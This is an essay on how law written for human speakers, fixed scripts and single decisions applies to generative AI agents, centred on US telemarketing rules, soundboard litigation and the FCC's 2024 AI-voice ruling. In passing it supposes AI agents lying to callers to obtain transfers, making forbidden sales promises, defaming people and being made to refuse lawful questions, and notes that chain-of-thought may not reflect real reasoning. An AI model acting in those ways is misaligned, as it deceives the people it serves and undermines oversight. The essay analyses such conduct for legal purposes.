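# Rules written for human speakers, fixed scripts and single decisions, applied to generative AI

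## What the old rules assume and how generative agents differ

A generative agent is an AI system that composes its own words or actions in response to each situation instead of selecting them from a list written in advance. Companies now use such agents to sell by telephone, answer investors' questions, give health information, caption conversations and screen applications. Law already governed all of this work, and most of that law is older than the agents. Its drafters pictured a person speaking, a recording or program that always says the same thing, or a decision that a person makes at one identifiable moment. Regulators have had to work out how their rules apply to a system that resembles none of these.

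In *The Developing Law of AI*, the legal scholar Kaminski describes the field's early debates as being about a "substitution effect": what the law should do when an AI system replaces a human driver, doctor or judge. The underlying difficulty is much older than AI. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) compared the legal trouble that followed railways, computers, genetic testing and in vitro fertilisation, and observed that drafters always work in a particular technological setting, with stated and unstated beliefs about what is possible. For example, traffic law limits the speed of cars because they can go fast enough to kill, but doesn't limit their altitude because they cannot fly. A built-in assumption is a belief of this kind that a rule takes for granted about who or what it governs.

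### A phone tree and a generative agent

A scripted system is a recording, phone tree or rule-based chatbot whose every possible output somebody wrote beforehand and can read before use. Suppose a bank's phone tree has callers choose from five options at each of four menus, then plays a closing message. It has 5^4 = 625 complete paths, which use 156 menus (1 + 5 + 25 + 125) and 625 closing messages, or 781 recordings in all. An employee who spent two minutes on each path could check the entire line in about 21 hours. If the bank's lawyer dislikes one message, the bank can replace it and know that no caller will hear the old one.

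Now the bank puts a generative agent on the same line. The caller talks freely, and the agent builds each reply a word or part of a word at a time, choosing among several likely continuations based on everything said so far. With just ten plausible choices at each of twenty words, a single reply could take 10^20 forms. The reply after that would depend on what the caller said next, which nobody can list either, so the employee has no finite list to work through.

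The bank can still read the instructions it gives the agent, forbid certain subjects and run test calls. But test calls can't establish that a given sentence will never occur, as reading all 625 paths through a fixed script can. If 3,000 test calls produce no bad answer, and the tests resemble real calls, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. On a line that takes a million calls a year, that could still mean up to 1,000 bad ones.

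Whether a system is scripted or generative depends on its output. A system that plays one of the 781 recordings is still scripted, even if it uses AI to understand the caller's speech.

### Three assumptions and four misfires

The assumption of a human speaker is easiest to see in US defamation law, where a public figure who sues must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That test requires a publisher with a state of mind that a court can examine. Gervais and Nay (2026) note in *The Phantom Agent* that the law of intent as a whole developed on the belief that intentional action is necessarily human. The assumption made licensing and blame possible, because a state can examine a person, grant a licence and later revoke it, and a court can ask what that person knew at the time.

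Brokerage advertising is an example of a fixed script. The rules of FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, have long required a qualified supervisor to approve many advertisements before use. This advance review works because customers see the same text the supervisor read, so one approval covers every later showing.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation assumes single decisions. It gives people rights when an organisation takes "a decision based solely on automated processing" about them. A single decision can be tested and explained, because an auditor can change one fact in an application, run it again and compare the results, and the applicant can ask why they were refused. Copyright law makes a similar assumption. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that the doctrine of fair use, which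 excuses some unlicensed copying, compares one new work with one original. They think this comparison makes little sense for programs that can generate an endless supply of new works.

A licensed broker who reads an approved script and recommends a particular purchase fits all three assumptions. Replacing that broker with a generative agent breaks each of them.

A misfire is a result at odds with a rule's purpose. Some misfires exist before any new technology appears, because drafters often accept a loose fit between a rule's words and its purpose to keep the rule easy to understand. Bennett Moses argues that a new technology upsets this trade-off without anyone having chosen the result. Her running example is a ban on vehicles in a park, which a council might adopt to keep the park quiet and clean.

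A rule may apply to things it should not, as the park ban would to an imaginary "bubble car" that makes no noise or fumes and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. It may also miss things it should cover, such as a noisy hover car that flies over the grass. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a real example of the second problem. Congress meant it to compensate copyright owners for digital copying but wrote it with digital tape in mind, and it has done nothing about the far larger volume of copying over the internet.

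Sometimes a rule is impossible to satisfy. American courts once admitted a business record without its author's testimony only if the record was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computer systems constantly update their records and discard the originals, so a firm that kept its books on a computer had no record that met this test. Many courts therefore altered the rule.

In the remaining kind of misfire, people obey a rule only in form. Some American states wanted to keep the range open for cattle drovers, so they denied farmers compensation for damage by stray cattle unless the farmers had put up a proper fence. Then barbed wire made fencing cheap, farmers could meet the statutes' condition exactly, and the range closed. Bennett Moses reasonably classifies this case as obsolescence, but it also shows how people can follow a rule to the letter while its purpose fails.

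A rule can fail in different ways depending on how a regulator reads it. Suppose the law required a bank supervisor to hear every message before a customer does. If "message" means each reply, a bank using a generative agent cannot comply. If it means the bank's instructions to the agent, the supervisor can approve them in an afternoon but will learn little about what callers will hear.

### Rules, standards and technology neutrality

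A drafter who worries about misfires can choose looser words. Lawyers call a precise command a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and a general one a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards, when it judges what someone did. How detailed the law is is a separate question, since either kind can be crude or intricate. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to use because each person has to guess what a court would say. Kaplow added that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply find out how it applies to them.

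Suppose a rule costs $1,000,000 to write and $1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $10 each time. The rule becomes cheaper after 100,000 uses. An agent that handles a million calls a year passes that point in just over five weeks, so the volume of AI conversation favours rules. Novelty favours standards, because whoever writes a rule has to know in advance what to put in it. Regulators of generative agents face both high volume and high novelty, and Kaplow's analysis does not by itself settle which should carry more weight.

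Precise words have uncertain edges too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the ban on vehicles in the park famous. *The Dynamics of Open Texture* (Kendrick, 2023) quotes the passage in which Hart says the ban plainly covers an automobile, then asks about bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes. A general word has a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. A careful drafter can shrink the fringe in Hart's example by defining whether bicycles count as vehicles.

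The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a deeper uncertainty, which no drafter can remove because it comes from things that do not yet exist. Bennett Moses's best example is the word "mother". Until in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was always its genetic mother, so a lawmaker in 1800 had no reason to say which of the two a custody rule meant. The word "speaker" is now similarly unclear. The person who composed a sentence on a sales call used to be the person who held the licence and could answer for what was said. With a generative agent, a model composes the sentence, a company answers for it, and possibly nobody holds a licence.

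Many lawyers respond to these problems by asking for technology-neutral rules, which apply in the same way whatever tool or person does the regulated thing. Bennett Moses identifies two claims in favour of such rules, that they avoid favouring one technology over an equivalent one and that they should last longer. She accepts the first claim for technologies that already exist. For example, a law that requires anti-lock brakes on every car excludes other systems that stop a car equally well, while a law that sets a maximum stopping distance from a given speed on a wet road lets all of them compete.

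The second claim is weaker. A future car might brake poorly but bounce harmlessly off obstacles, or have radar that warns of hazards much earlier. It would fail the stopping test yet protect life as well as any other car. The drafter can choose a more general aim, but each step toward generality makes the law less useful in practice, and a law that everyone must act to preserve human life would give a car maker no guidance. Neutrality can also be unfair. Bennett Moses thinks there is a case for restricting unsolicited faxes more tightly than unsolicited emails because their costs differ.

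She advises drafting at the highest level of generality that still works in practice and replacing shorthand with what it stands for, so that "document" becomes a preserved communication. She leaves the rest largely to agencies, which can revise a rule faster than a legislature can, and to courts that read rules by their purpose. (She also counted on courts to accept agencies' readings of unclear statutes, a practice the US Supreme Court ended in 2024.) Her history is a set of illustrations, so it cannot show how often neutral drafting fails, but it does show that neutral wording about tools offers no protection when the change affects who is acting.

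### Conduct without intentions

Ayres and Balkin argue that when a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, it makes no sense to ask whether it acted with knowledge or malice, because it has no intentions in the human sense. If liability depends on intention, a company might escape it by having software communicate on its behalf.

Ayres and Balkin's remedy is to hold AI programs to objective standards, which the law already uses widely. Some of these standards ascribe an intention, as when the law treats a person who knew that an injury was substantially certain as having intended it. Others ignore intention and compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and they would require reasonable care from the people who design, train and deploy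 it. Those people or their companies are always ultimately responsible. A company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a person with an AI agent, and work that carries the highest duty, such as managing a client's money in the client's interest, should still carry that duty when the company uses AI for it.

The proposal also shifts attention from single outputs to the process behind them. In defamation, Ayres and Balkin would compare the chatbot to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. In copyright, a company could defend itself by showing it took reasonable steps to reduce the risk of copying, such as using filters, and courts would not have to examine every output.

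Ayres and Balkin have to explain why the law ever considers a person's actual state of mind. Their answer relies on *Counterman v. Colorado*, the 2023 Supreme Court case on prosecutions for threats, where the Court required proof of a culpable mental state because people afraid of the courts will censor themselves. Software has no such fear, but the company behind it does, and may make its agent refuse lawful questions to avoid lawsuits. Ayres and Balkin consider the listeners who would lose out and reply that speech gets the same protection whether we start from the speaker's rights or the listener's. That reply does not quite address the worry about an over-cautious company.

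Gervais and Nay raise a different objection to the proposal, which they cite as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI systems cannot have intentions because they lack minds. They say this view overestimates how much the law of intent has ever depended on minds. Courts enforce a contract according to what a party's words and conduct conveyed, even if the party was privately joking, and they convict corporations of crimes that require intent. Gervais and Nay think the useful question is when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. Their label overstates the disagreement, since Ayres and Balkin also want the law to ascribe intentions, and both pairs place responsibility on human beings and their companies.

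*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) goes further than Ayres and Balkin and proposes treating an AI agent as a "legal actor", an entity that has duties but no rights. The paper argues that a knife cannot be blamed for a stabbing, but that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. To establish an agent's mental state, a court could treat it as knowing any information someone had fed into it, and could infer its aims from its instructions or from its chain of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. The paper warns that this reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, so an innocent-looking record proves little. Where none of this works, the law could drop the mental element and require proof only that the agent made a false statement to get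 someone's property.

The choice matters when, for example, a bank trains and tests its agent with care, but the agent still lies to a confused caller to get them to make a transfer. Under a test of reasonable care, the bank may have met its duty, unless the law holds it responsible for the agent as it would for an employee. Under the approach of O'Keefe et al., the lie itself is a breach, and what the bank owes as a result is still to be decided. The objective approach is easier for regulators to adopt because it needs no new kind of legal actor, but it is less useful to them when a rule was meant to put a particular, qualified person on the line.

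### How agencies translate a rule

A regulator translates an existing rule by making it apply to AI. The methods differ mainly in whom they bind and how easily the agency can reverse them. Much of the account below comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure.

- A declaratory ruling is an agency's formal statement of what an existing law or rule means, made without writing a new rule. According to ACUS's *Declaratory Orders* (2015), it binds the agency and the party it names, and only on the facts that the ruling assumes. For everyone else it is non-binding guidance. The agency may change its position later if it explains why, and courts can review the ruling. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone calls, holds this power under a section of the Code of Federal Regulations headed *Declaratory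 rulings*.
- A reminder or other guidance tells firms how the agency reads its rules, often simply that the rules already cover AI. It needs no public consultation and, as ACUS notes, lacks the force of law, though the rule behind it keeps its own force. The Congressional Research Service (2021) explains that courts will sometimes review guidance anyway, for instance when it imposes obligations that go beyond the existing rules.
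- Enforcement discretion is an agency's announced choice not to enforce a rule in a defined set of cases. The rule stays on the books. The agency can withdraw the promise, and a private person who has a right to sue under the rule can generally still do so.
- A rule amendment changes the text and has the force of law for everyone the rule covers. An agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments first.
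- A new statute binds everyone, the agency included, and usually takes longest. A Massachusetts court ruled in 1842 that railway workers bore the risk of accidents caused by fellow workers. Congress removed one of the employers' defences in 1893, for railways that failed to fit required safety equipment. As late as 1890, only 16,287 of 94,787 new American freight cars had train brakes.
- A waiver excuses a party from a requirement, and a regulatory sandbox does so for named firms for a limited time, with supervision and reporting. The authority has to come from somewhere. ACUS's *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* speaks of a waiver where Congress expressly allowed the agency to excuse people and of an exemption where the permission is only implied. The Regulatory Review's *How Agencies Should Use Waivers and Exemptions* gives drones as an example of a new technology that calls for such flexibility.

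A declaratory ruling can settle whether a doubtful case falls within a word's meaning, but an agency cannot use one to stretch the word past that meaning, so a rule that plainly misses generative agents needs an amendment or a statute. Waivers and enforcement discretion help firms when a rule wrongly covers them or requires the impossible, but they also remove any protection the rule gave the public unless the agency attaches conditions. The hardest problem to correct is a company obeying a rule in form only. Declaratory proceedings usually begin when a company in doubt files a petition, and a company that can easily satisfy the letter of a rule has no reason to file one. The agency has to find the problem through its own inspections or through complaints from customers, who may not know that a rule existed.

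## Soundboard calls: the first dispute over a half-human, half-recorded speaker

Before any company put a generative agent on a sales call, US regulators had to classify calls in which a person listened but answered by playing recordings. Telemarketers call the equipment a soundboard, and some call it avatar technology. In *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described an operator who listens to the person called and picks recorded clips in reply. The operator might play an introduction if the person asks who is calling, or a response to a specific objection if the person already owns an alarm. The operator can break in and speak at any time, and can also run several calls at once.

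In a live call, a person normally listens, decides how to answer, and speaks in their own voice. Because people have only one voice, they can hold only one such conversation at a time. With soundboard, a person still listens and decides, at least when operators use it as its makers describe, but recorded clips replace the person's voice. The other available label, "prerecorded message", suggests a recording that plays the same way regardless of what the called person does, whereas the order of soundboard clips depends on the conversation.

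### The 2009 letter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has regulated sales calls under its Telemarketing Sales Rule since 1995. In 2003 it addressed dialling machines that rang more people than a call centre had staff to talk to, by requiring telemarketers to connect anyone who answered to a sales representative within two seconds of the end of their greeting. This in effect outlawed recorded campaigns, because a call that consists only of a recording never reaches a representative. In 2008 the FTC explicitly banned any telemarketing call that "delivers a prerecorded message" unless the recipient has agreed in writing to receive such calls. The agency reasoned that an unwanted call intrudes far more when no human is on the other end.

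Call Assistant, a company that used soundboards, then asked FTC staff whether the new provision covered its calls. It said that its agents heard every word the recipient spoke, chose each response and could interrupt any clip. Lois Greisman, an associate director at the agency, replied in September 2009 that the provision did not apply. She reasoned that the FTC had wanted to stop recordings that turn the telephone into a one-way advertising device, while Call Assistant had described a two-way conversation. She added that the opinion held only if the company's practices matched its description, and that the commissioners who head the agency had not adopted it.

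Call Assistant had not mentioned that one agent might handle several calls.

### The evidence and the reversal

The FTC began to receive complaints from people who got recorded replies that did not fit their questions. Some had asked for a live person and never got one, and others said the call ended when they asked a question. Staff also found that companies routinely had operators handle more than one call at once, and that some of these companies cited the 2009 letter as a defence when consumers sued them.

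The replies went wrong because an operator handling several conversations at once could not hear everything the recipients said. Suppose each clip lasts eight seconds and each recipient answers for four. The operator then has to listen for four seconds in every 12 to follow one conversation, and for eight to follow two, which works only if the two recipients never talk at once. Three conversations take all 12 seconds and leave no time to choose a clip, so the operator has to miss part of what somebody says.

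In February 2016 representatives of a telemarketing trade group met FTC staff and acknowledged that operators often handled more than one call at a time. One of them said that no call centre would use soundboard if the FTC limited each agent to one call at a time, because the equipment paid for itself only if each agent handled more calls.

Greisman withdrew the 2009 letter on 10 November 2016, effective 12 May 2017, on two grounds. First, staff had accepted soundboard as a substitute for the agent's own voice, but agents were using it to hold several conversations at once, which nobody can do with their own voice. *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, quotes the 2016 letter's finding that many of these calls were not "a normal, continuous, two-way conversation". Second, soundboard calls play recorded audio, so under the wording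 of the rule they deliver a prerecorded message.

Both grounds apply to an operator who handles four recipients at once, but only the second applies to one who gives a single recipient full attention.

### Operators with accents or disabilities

The Soundboard Association, the trade group for companies that made or used the equipment, had warned staff that the change would destroy an industry and eliminate jobs for people with disabilities. It argued that recordings let companies employ people whom customers would otherwise struggle to understand because of an accent or a disability. Its members predicted thousands of lost jobs, and one company expected to lose at least 80% of its revenue.

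This objection is strong against the second ground. An operator with a speech impairment who takes one call at a time and chooses every recorded reply now needs a signed agreement before calling a stranger. A colleague with a clear voice can call without one, provided the number is not on the national Do Not Call registry and the person has not told the company to stop. Both operators give the recipient the same attention. Staff could have kept the 2009 letter and specified that it covered only one call at a time per operator. The appeals judges later remarked that the letter may never have permitted anything else.

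The trade group's remark in February 2016 counts against the objection. If call centres would have dropped soundboard under a one-call limit, few of them can have bought it mainly to accommodate their workers, and an exception for one-to-one calls would have saved few jobs. The exception would also have been hard to enforce, because a recipient cannot tell how many other people the operator is talking to. But the remark concerned the costs of call centres in general, and neither the majority nor the dissenting judge in the later lawsuit cited a count of operators with accents or disabilities. An exception would have had little downside for the FTC and would have removed an unfair result for any such operators.

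The predicted collapse was not complete. The FTC reported in *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024), the notice explaining the rule's latest amendments, that soundboard use was continuing. The agency had asked the public how many telemarketers used soundboards and how many calls they made with them, but received no answers.

### Why the lawsuit failed

The association sued before the reversal took effect. It argued that staff had in substance written a new rule without the required public notice and comment, and that the rule restricted speech based on its content, because charities may send recorded calls to previous donors but not to strangers. The district court rejected both arguments in April 2017. It thought the letter merely interpreted the existing rule.

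A year later the appeals court threw the case out by two votes to one without deciding whether staff had read the rule correctly. A company can normally challenge only "final agency action", which must mark the end of an agency's decision-making and have legal consequences. Judge Wilkins, for the majority, found that the letter failed the first requirement because it gave the opinion of staff rather than the commissioners. Under FTC regulations, a company that gives the commissioners full and accurate facts and relies in good faith on their advice is safe from prosecution by the agency. Staff advice carries no such protection, and staff can withdraw it without notice. The association could still ask the commissioners for an opinion, or dispute the staff's reading if the agency ever brought a case. Wilkins also worried that if companies could sue over informal letters, staff would become slower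 and less willing to write them.

Judge Millett's dissent considered the letter's effect on the companies, which had no right to appeal a staff opinion. Staff had issued 57 of the 59 advisory opinions on the FTC's website, and the commissioners had not reviewed a staff opinion in either of the other two. The agency can collect penalties only from a company that knew, or should have known, that a rule prohibited its conduct, and the letter would help prove that knowledge. Millett estimated that a single contract could expose a company to about $14.5 million in penalties a year, at roughly $40,000 per violation with each day counted separately. A company could either shut down its soundboard business or run that risk. She would have allowed immediate review of letters that state a definite legal position, set a compliance date and expose companies to serious penalties.

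The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2019 (Mauro and Coyle, 2019, *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'*). Millett seems right about the practical effect, since a staff letter had changed an industry's legal position on a fixed date and no court could decide whether the letter was correct. The majority also had a fair point, because the association had never put the question to the commissioners. The commissioners adopted the staff's reading in the 2024 notice, more than seven years after the letter.

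### The FCC's ruling

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces a separate law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which requires prior consent for many calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In January 2019, NorthStar, an alarm company, petitioned the FCC to rule that soundboard calls fall outside the Act. Yodel had made soundboard calls for NorthStar, and in July a federal court in Oklahoma held Yodel liable for calling without consent and NorthStar responsible as well. Yodel filed its own petition in September. According to Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2019), Yodel argued that soundboard calls allow a high degree of human interaction and so are not the kind of prerecorded call the Act prohibits. If the FCC disagreed, Yodel wanted a retroactive waiver for calls made before 12 May 2017, when the FTC staff's reversal took effect.

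Consumer groups opposed both petitions. In its *Yodel Petition Comments*, the National Consumer Law Center objected that Yodel treated the Act as covering only calls that are "entirely prerecorded", when it covers any call that uses a prerecorded voice.

The FCC's Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau, rather than its commissioners, refused both the ruling and the waiver in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Denies TCPA Petitions from NorthStar Alarm* (2020). JD Supra's *New Year, New Rules* quoted the bureau's main finding, that "soundboard callers use a prerecorded voice to deliver a message". A caller who opens with a recording needs consent even if a live agent controls that recording. The bureau did not need evidence about agents handling several calls at once or replying poorly, because the Act's wording concerns the voice, which soundboard replaces with a recording. Because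 the ruling is framed around how a call begins, it is less clear whether the caller needs consent when an agent opens in their own voice and plays a recorded disclaimer later.

### What telemarketers must keep

Classification also determines which records a company must keep. In 2024 the FTC rewrote its record-keeping requirements for companies for the first time since 1995, explaining that it had trouble identifying who was behind a campaign, obtaining call logs, and linking those logs to what the callers had said.

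The current section 310.5 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, imposes two relevant duties. A seller or telemarketer must keep a copy of each "substantially different" telemarketing script and each "unique prerecorded message" for five years after last using it. It must also keep a record of each call for five years after making the record. That record includes the seller, the product, the numbers, the time and duration, and any script and prerecorded message used. A telemarketer who dials a number by hand may leave out the numbers, time, duration and outcome, but must still note the script. The old retention period was two years. The duty to keep scripts and messages took effect in May 2024, and the FTC gave companies until 15 October 2024 to comply with the duty to keep call records.

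Section 310.5 does not use the word "soundboard", but the FTC stated in the accompanying notice that "prerecorded message" includes calls made with a "digital soundboard". It chose that term to cover any digital or sound technology that a telemarketer uses to convey a verbal message.

Two industry objections became more important once generative agents arrived. Sirius XM, the radio company, complained that keeping a copy of every unique recording would produce massive amounts of data. The FTC replied that recorded messages are usually short and that a company needs only one copy of each unique message, however often it plays. A trade group pointed out that good telemarketers depart from their scripts or ignore them. The FTC answered that "there is still a script associated with a particular call".

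### Ten thousand calls, two ways

Suppose a company makes 10,000 soundboard calls, each to a different person, using a set of 60 clips that average eight seconds. It must keep the 60 audio files, which total eight minutes, along with 10,000 call records and a written agreement from each person it called. The 2024 notice is somewhat unclear about whether the FTC also wants audio of each call, but the text of the regulation requires the company to keep only each unique message.

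These records help investigators find false claims. If clip 37 falsely promises a 30% cut in energy bills, an investigator can find it in eight minutes and then search the call records for everyone who heard it. The records are less useful for detecting the practices that led staff to reverse their position. A list of the clips used in a call, without the recipient's words, cannot show whether the replies made sense. Start times and durations could reveal an operator handling several calls at once, but only if the company also logs which operator took each call.

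If a generative agent makes the 10,000 calls, speaking for 90 seconds in each and never repeating itself, the records the company must keep depend on whether the agent's speech counts as a prerecorded message.

| | 60 soundboard clips | Generated speech, if not "prerecorded" | Generated speech, if "prerecorded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of what callers may say or said | 60 clips, 8 minutes | The agent's written instructions, if they count as a script | All the agent's speech, 250 hours |
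| Call records | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Written agreements to receive recorded calls | 10,000 | None | 10,000 |
| Can an investigator trace a false claim? | Yes | Rarely | Yes, by searching transcripts |

In the ordinary sense, generated speech is not prerecorded, because the agent composes each sentence after the recipient has spoken. The company could then keep its instructions to the agent and enter the same document in all 10,000 call records. If those instructions forbade promises about energy bills but the agent made such promises in 1,400 of the calls, the records would contain the prohibition and no trace of the promises. Complete records would therefore make the company look better than it was. The FTC's reply about scripts made sense for employees, who usually stay close to the script and can testify about what they said, but an agent's instructions may contain none of the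 sentences it speaks.

The FTC's broad phrase about digital and sound technologies supports a broader reading, but the same notice includes cloned voices only to the extent that cloning "creates a prerecorded message". The FCC ruled in 2024 that an AI-generated voice is an artificial voice under the Act it enforces, but the FTC's provision doesn't include that term.

If generated speech does count, the FTC's answer to Sirius XM no longer helps, because every message is unique and the company must keep them all. The burden is still small, since 250 hours of sound at ordinary telephone quality takes up about 7.2 gigabytes, and many systems already produce the agent's words as text that a company could store for almost nothing. The rule already requires a seller to record the entire transaction when it already holds a customer's account details and offers a free trial that turns into a paid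 subscription. Extending that duty to generated calls would also give investigators the recipient's side of the conversation, which the soundboard records lack.

A company that argues its generated calls are not prerecorded must also meet the 2003 amendment's requirement, still in force, to connect people to a "sales representative" within two seconds. Section 310.4, which contains the requirement, does not define the term. If it means a human being, a company that uses a generative agent for the whole call breaks the rule almost every time someone answers. If a generative agent qualifies, the company may call strangers who are not on the Do Not Call registry with no person on the line and no written consent.

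## When an AI voice that converses counts as an artificial voice

A company that uses a generative agent for sales calls to strangers must comply with the Telephone Consumer Protection Act as well as the FTC's rule. Congress passed the Act in 1991 to deal with machines that dialled one number after another and played recorded advertisements. The Act restricts the use of any "artificial or prerecorded voice" but defines neither "artificial" nor "prerecorded". This hardly mattered in 1991, because no machine could hold a conversation.

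### Consent, exemptions and damages

One provision forbids using an artificial or prerecorded voice to call cellphones and a few sensitive kinds of line, such as emergency numbers and hospital rooms, without the prior express consent of the person called. A separate provision forbids using such a voice "to deliver a message" to home telephones without consent. Neither provision applies to someone who dials by hand and speaks in their own voice.

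The form of consent depends on the purpose of the call. For an informational call, such as a dental appointment reminder, the FCC has long accepted that people who knowingly give a business their number have agreed to receive calls there. For a call that advertises or sells, FCC regulations require a signed agreement, on paper or electronic, that authorises the seller to make artificial or prerecorded sales calls to that number. The seller can't make signing a condition of buying anything. The Act itself requires only "prior express consent", not a signature.

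Emergency calls need no consent, and Congress allowed the FCC to add exemptions. A caller with no commercial purpose may leave up to three recorded messages on a home telephone in any 30 days, which is how campaign messages still reach landlines. For cellphones, Congress allowed exemptions only for calls that cost the recipient nothing. The FCC has exempted package delivery notices, some health-care messages and banks' fraud alerts, with limits on each. For example, a bank may send no more than three messages about one event over three days.

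A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for their actual loss or $500, whichever is greater, and a court may raise the award to as much as $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. Each call counts separately. For example, a company might use a generative agent to make one sales call to each of 10,000 people, relying on signed agreements to be called. If 800 of those agreements are worthless because a supplier of sales leads invented them, the company owes 800 × $500 = $400,000, or up to $1.2 million if it knew. With no agreements at all, it owes between $5 million and $15 million. At 10 cents a minute and 90 seconds a call, the whole campaign costs $1,500, the same as three successful claims at the basic rate.

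### The ruling of February 2024

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's, urging them to skip the primary and "save" their votes for November. The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls two months earlier, and 26 state attorneys general had just asked it to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. The FCC responded with a declaratory ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which it adopted on 2 February and released on 8 February, with immediate effect.

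The commissioners reasoned that a cloned or invented voice is artificial "because a person is not speaking", and that a call in which AI plays recorded speech uses a prerecorded voice. In both cases the caller needs consent and must identify the responsible business at the start of the message. A sales call must also offer a way to opt out. The commissioners cited a 2023 case about text messages in which a federal appeals court described artificial voices as including those that AI generates. Nobody who filed comments opposed the conclusion.

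The commissioners refused any exception for "technologies that purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent", even if a system listens and answers as a live employee would. They relied on the FCC's 2020 soundboard decision, reasoning that if a human operator on the line does not excuse a call that opens with a recording, software that imitates an operator does not excuse one either. LexBlog (2024) pointed out that the commissioners had tied their conclusion to "current" AI technologies, which leaves some room to revisit it.

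The New Hampshire call was a poor test of whether an AI voice counts as artificial, because every voter heard the same clip and the word "prerecorded" already covered it. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million under a different law, against falsifying caller ID. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. The FCC's ruling on AI voices made far more difference to agents that compose their replies during the call, because their speech isn't prerecorded and only the word "artificial" can cover it.

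### Who speaks and who composes

The FCC's reading serves the purpose of the Act for most sales calls. Congress had found that people regard automated calls as a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, whatever their content. The nuisance depends heavily on volume, and a generative agent can place as many calls as a system that plays recordings. An exception for systems that sound like live agents would also have widened as the systems improved, until it covered nearly every automated call.

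This reading puts a responsive agent in the same class as a recording, even though an agent that can explain a bill, or accept that the person already owns an alarm and end the call, is not a one-way advertising device. The commissioners acknowledged that AI calls need not annoy or deceive everyone, and answered that people who want them can consent. That is good enough for a clinic whose patients have given it their numbers. It is less satisfying for a small firm that could lawfully have an employee cold-call a stranger but needs the stranger's signed consent before its AI agent may hold the same conversation.

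The odder results come from the reason the commissioners gave. If a voice is artificial because no person is speaking, the test depends on who produces the sound, not who composes the words. The table applies this test to five callers who each dial one cellphone by hand, assuming the number is not on the Do Not Call registry.

| Caller | Who composes the words | What produces the sound | Consent needed? |
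|---|---|---|---|
| Sales employee | The employee | The employee's voice | No |
| Sales employee reading out a generative agent's replies | The agent | The employee's voice | No |
| Soundboard operator | The company, in advance | Recordings | Yes |
| Generative agent | The agent | Software | Yes |
| Person with a speech disability who types each sentence | The person | Software | Yes |

The Act would treat the second caller's call as an ordinary human one even if the caller repeated an AI system's words exactly, including any false promise it made. It treats the last caller's call as a robocall, although that caller has thought of every word. Call-centre software that changes an employee's accent as they speak is harder to classify. The FCC's reason does not apply, because the employee is speaking, but the ruling also extends to any voice "simulated or generated through AI technology", and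 that wording might apply.

British regulations from 2003 avoid the problem with the typed call by restricting a system only if it can both automatically start a series of calls to several numbers and transmit sounds "which are not live speech". A company's generative agent that calls a list of numbers meets both conditions, but a speech device that a person types into, dialing one friend at a time, meets only the second.

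### The proposal on disclosure and disability

In August 2024, months after its ruling *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC proposed new rules in a notice of the same name. Callers who use an AI-generated voice would have to say so at the beginning of each call. When asking for consent, they would also have to explain that it may cover AI-generated calls, and a written agreement for sales calls would have to authorise AI-generated calls specifically.

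The proposed definition of an AI-generated call included any artificial voice or text that a caller produces with "computational technology", which would seem to cover a school that uses ordinary speech software to read out a snow-day notice. A parent who heard the required announcement would not learn whether the voice could answer a question. EPIC (2024), a privacy group, argued that the duties should apply to calls likely to deceive or confuse people, meaning interactive calls and calls that clone a human voice to misrepresent the caller. This narrower scope is better because recipients most need to know whether they are talking to a human being, and a stilted recording already makes that clear.

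INCOMPAS (2024), a telecommunications trade group, responded to the whole proposal by arguing that another layer of consent would do little, because criminals who clone voices don't ask for consent. Criminals do ignore consent rules, but the same argument would apply to every such rule, and most companies that use these agents are trying to stay within the law. Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* reported that political consultants opposed the plan, while Consumer Reports and AARP, which represents older Americans, supported it. AARP thought the announcement would alert people to possible fraud.

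The FCC also proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities from the consent and identification requirements when they call using any technology that helps them communicate. It expected few such calls, mostly to friends and family, and asked whether scammers might abuse the exemption. The calls could not contain advertising or telemarketing, so the exemption would not have helped the soundboard operators whose jobs the industry had said it was defending, or a self-employed bookkeeper with a speech impairment who calls local shops to offer bookkeeping.

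More than two years later, the FCC appears to have adopted neither the disclosures nor the exemption. Its October 2026 order amending the consent rules dealt with other matters. The ruling's literal terms therefore still cover a person who calls with a synthetic voice. The practical risk is probably small, since friends who gave the caller their numbers have consented, but the caller is relying on other people's good sense.

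### Courts can read the Act for themselves

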